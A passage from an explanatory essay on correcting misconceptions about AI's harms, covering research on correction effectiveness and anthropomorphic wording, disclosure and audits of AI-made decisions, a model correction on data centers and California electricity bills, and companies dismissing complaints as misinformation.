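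The separate figures are more encouraging than the combined one. People who had read a correction believed the false claim 0.39 standard deviations less than people who hadn't, but 0.34 more than people who had never heard the claim. Corrections therefore removed very roughly half of the false claim's effect. Chan and Albarracin defend the combined figure because they think the 0.39 alone is more prone to bias.

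In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared several formats in four experiments and found that giving people the correct facts mattered far more than how the correction presented them. Other researchers found no evidence that corrections work better when they explain whether the false claim began as a lie or an honest mistake. So someone correcting a story about AI layoffs doesn't have to prove that the employer lied.

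It matters whether people trust the source of a correction. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and the chatbot was less persuasive if they had first read that it was biased toward the other party. An AI company has a more obvious interest in how people see AI's harms than in most economic questions, so neither the company nor its chatbot is a good choice to tell people that they blame AI too much.

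### Describing AI as if it were a person

Critics of phrases such as "the AI decided" worry that this wording leads people to blame software instead of the company behind it, or to fear the software more than they should. If the critics are right, plainer language would be an easy remedy.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about a chatbot whose dangerous medical advice put people in the hospital. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company had created the chatbot, and the recommendation "was generated" by it. Petersen and Almor report that the first version shifted some responsibility from the company to the AI, depending on people's experience with AI. But the average ratings hardly differed. The AI got 50 out of 100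 in the first version and 49 in the second, while the company got 72 and 69, which is the opposite of the reported shift. This is weak evidence that the wording matters. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* describes an experiment in which people gave an AI system more responsibility when the story presented it as an artist instead of an artist's tool. But that changes the AI's role in the story, which is a bigger difference than a change of grammar.

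A larger experiment found that humanlike language had little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the participants read versions with humanlike language, for example that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about losing control of AI, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

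The researchers compared the groups with a *Bayes factor*:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the wording has an effect / probability of the data if it has none

A Bayes factor of 4 means that the data are four times as likely if the wording has an effect as if it has none, and a factor of 1/4 means that they are four times as likely if it has none. Across both technologies, the data favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including responsibility and loss of control, and were inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For the articles about language models alone, the evidence on blame for the AI and on loss of control was also inconclusive, so a small effect there remains possible. A gradual effect from years of such language also remains possible, because everyone read the articles in a single session.

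Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, though they divided responsibility between users and developers much as before. The result on testing is less certain because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change. Still, it suggests that campaigners who use frightening articles might persuade people both that AI is dangerous and that a useful precaution is pointless.

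Editors who want readers to blame the right party probably won't achieve much by changing words, but they can do more by adding facts. "The AI rejected her" and "software rejected her" both leave out the people who made the decision. Readers can learn who made it from a sentence like "The employer set the software to reject anyone who had been out of work for a year."

### Records that show what AI did

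A newspaper can report who set up the software only if it can find out. Most disputes about AI's role in layoffs, hidden posts and rejected applications continue because only the company has the records. Governments could require companies to report serious incidents, tell people when AI made a decision about them, and let auditors check their records.

A good incident report lists the different factors that contributed to an accident, as the National Transportation Safety Board's did after the Uber crash in Arizona. The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and weak safety procedures, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the state's lax supervision of testing. A reader of that list can't easily conclude that the driver, the car or the company was solely to blame.

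A report on a wrongly denied insurance claim could follow the same pattern. It would cover what the software's maker knew from its tests, how the insurer had set up the software, what the claims adjuster saw, and how many minutes the adjuster had to decide. Because a full investigation can take more than a year, as it did in Arizona, investigators should also publish a short report within weeks that separates confirmed facts from open questions. Otherwise, people will accept whatever cause they heard first.

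Disclosure can give individuals information that a general report can't, but it's easy to write one that is uninformative. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants, 200 of them by software alone.

| Who gets a notice about AI | What an applicant can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The 200 whom software rejected | Whether software rejected her |
| All 1,000 | Nothing, since her chance of having been rejected by software is 20% with or without the notice |
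| Only 20 of the 200 | If she gets no notice, there is still an 18% chance that software rejected her (180 of 980) |

The second row describes an empty disclosure, such as a line at the bottom of every letter saying that the company "may use AI". The third row describes a false disclosure, which does more harm because applicants who get no notice will reasonably assume that a person read their application. The unchecked boxes on New York's layoff forms could mislead legislators in the same way, and an unenforced disclosure rule may only give companies an official channel for AI washing.

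A useful notice would say what the software did and how to challenge the result. American lenders already have to give rejected applicants the specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. An applicant who reads "Your application scored low because of a two-year gap in employment" can explain that she was caring for a sick parent, but she wouldn't know to do so if the notice said only "We use AI."

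Audits backed by fines give companies a financial reason to report their use of AI. If a company saves $100,000 by leaving AI out of a report and has a 5% chance of an audit that would catch it, the fine must exceed $2 million for the omission to cost more than it saves on average ($100,000 / 0.05). With a 50% chance, that threshold falls to $200,000. If officials wait for complaints from people who don't know that AI was involved, the chance of catching the omission is close to zero and no realistic fine will deter it. Who does the audit also matters. The state comptroller's auditors found far more potential violations of New York City's hiring software law than city officials had found at the same companies, and an auditor whom the employer chooses and pays would have less reason to look that hard.

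The public seems to value legal duties more than checks. Consumer Reports asked people what would give them the most confidence that technology companies would keep a promise to pay for their data centers' energy. Laws requiring them to pay were the most popular answer, at 47%, compared with 22% each for checks by the government and by nonprofit groups. But a law without checks would leave the public relying on the companies' own figures.

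### A model correction

A resident of California might say, "Data centers are the main reason our electricity bills have gone up." A correction for her could read like this:

> Wildfires have raised California's electricity bills much more than data centers have. Utilities charge customers for fire damage and for making power lines safer, which adds roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $20 a month for a household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours. Through late 2025, data centers added less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to wholesale prices in most of the state, or under 50 cents a month for the same household. We don't know how much of that came from AI, because data centers also run email and streaming video. We also don't know what each neighborhood paid for new power lines. Bills could still rise if companies build data centers faster than the grid can supply them, and state regulators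 decide how much of that cost households pay.

The first two sentences name the false claim and replace it with the real cause, an approach that Kan and colleagues' results support. Wildfires are a good replacement because Californians know about them and can see why they cost money. Watten and colleagues also attribute most of the state's increase of nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024 to wildfires. "Inflation" would be an accurate replacement for much of the country, but less satisfying because it doesn't explain why prices rose.

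The next part gives AI's role as a number. "Data centers had little effect" would leave readers to guess how little, and people who distrust utilities would guess high. The correction then includes what is still unknown, so a later finding that some neighborhoods paid more would not contradict it. To prevent complacency, the last two sentences describe a remaining risk and identify who can address it. There is no sign that this would distract people from other AI risks, since in the experiments on competing risks, headlines about catastrophe left worry about present harms unchanged.

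The same text would mislead people in Maryland, who need to hear that their belief is partly right. Zhou and colleagues call data centers the dominant cause of the record price in the mid-Atlantic power auction, a stronger claim than the industry-funded study of that auction makes.

For Texans, the correction would be mostly about future electricity costs. It should give a range, because one number would make a forecast look like a measurement. In Zhou and colleagues' model, building every announced data center by 2030 raises household costs in the warm half of the year by 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the weather. That is about $13 to $23 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The correction should also mention that companies may not build all the announced data centers.

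No experiment has tested this correction. To test it fairly, researchers could show it to a random half of a group of Californians, then ask the whole group about wildfires, data centers in California, data centers in the mid-Atlantic states, and AI in hiring. The correction would have worked if belief in the false claim fell and belief in the true ones held steady. If belief in the true claims fell too, the correction's last two sentences would have failed.

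### When companies call a complaint misinformation

Companies can use the idea of misattribution to dismiss people with good reasons to complain. *Data Centers* (2026), a report by the Rainey Center, an American policy group, on its poll of 1,010 registered voters, says that opposition to data centers is "built on a foundation of misinformation that crumbles when voters get the facts". Its evidence is that voters said they became more supportive after hearing statements in favor of data centers. But the pollsters tested eight arguments for building them and none against, and almost any opinion would seem to weaken under such a one-sided test.

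The most effective argument was itself misleading. Voters were told that people had spread lies about data centers and that "new data centers bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid". Some do, but developers have also asked to connect a great deal of new demand to the grid, as in New York. The questionnaire asked how voters felt about companies being "required" to build their own power, although a later question described the same pledge as voluntary and unenforceable. Because the poll measured support rather than discernment, a false statement that raised support counted as a success.

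The voters were also less easily reassured than the summary implies. Only 15% thought the voluntary pledge was sufficient, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. When asked to choose, 48% prioritized local concerns about electricity and water, even if companies then built more data centers abroad. Another 28% preferred making it easier to build in the US.

Correcting the claim about prices would leave many other complaints unanswered. In the Harvard/MIT poll that Axios described, worries about a community's quality of life counted twice as much as electricity prices in explaining whether people supported a data center. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), an analysis of Reddit comments, put 34% of them in a group about community resistance and secrecy. Reddit users don't represent the public, but facts about wholesale electricity prices can't answer their complaints about secrecy.

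A complaint isn't a misattribution just because it is unproven. If an insurance clerk says she lost her job because of AI, and the company replies that she can't prove it, the company has shown only that she doesn't have its records. Until it releases them or lets an auditor read them, nobody outside the company knows whether she is right.
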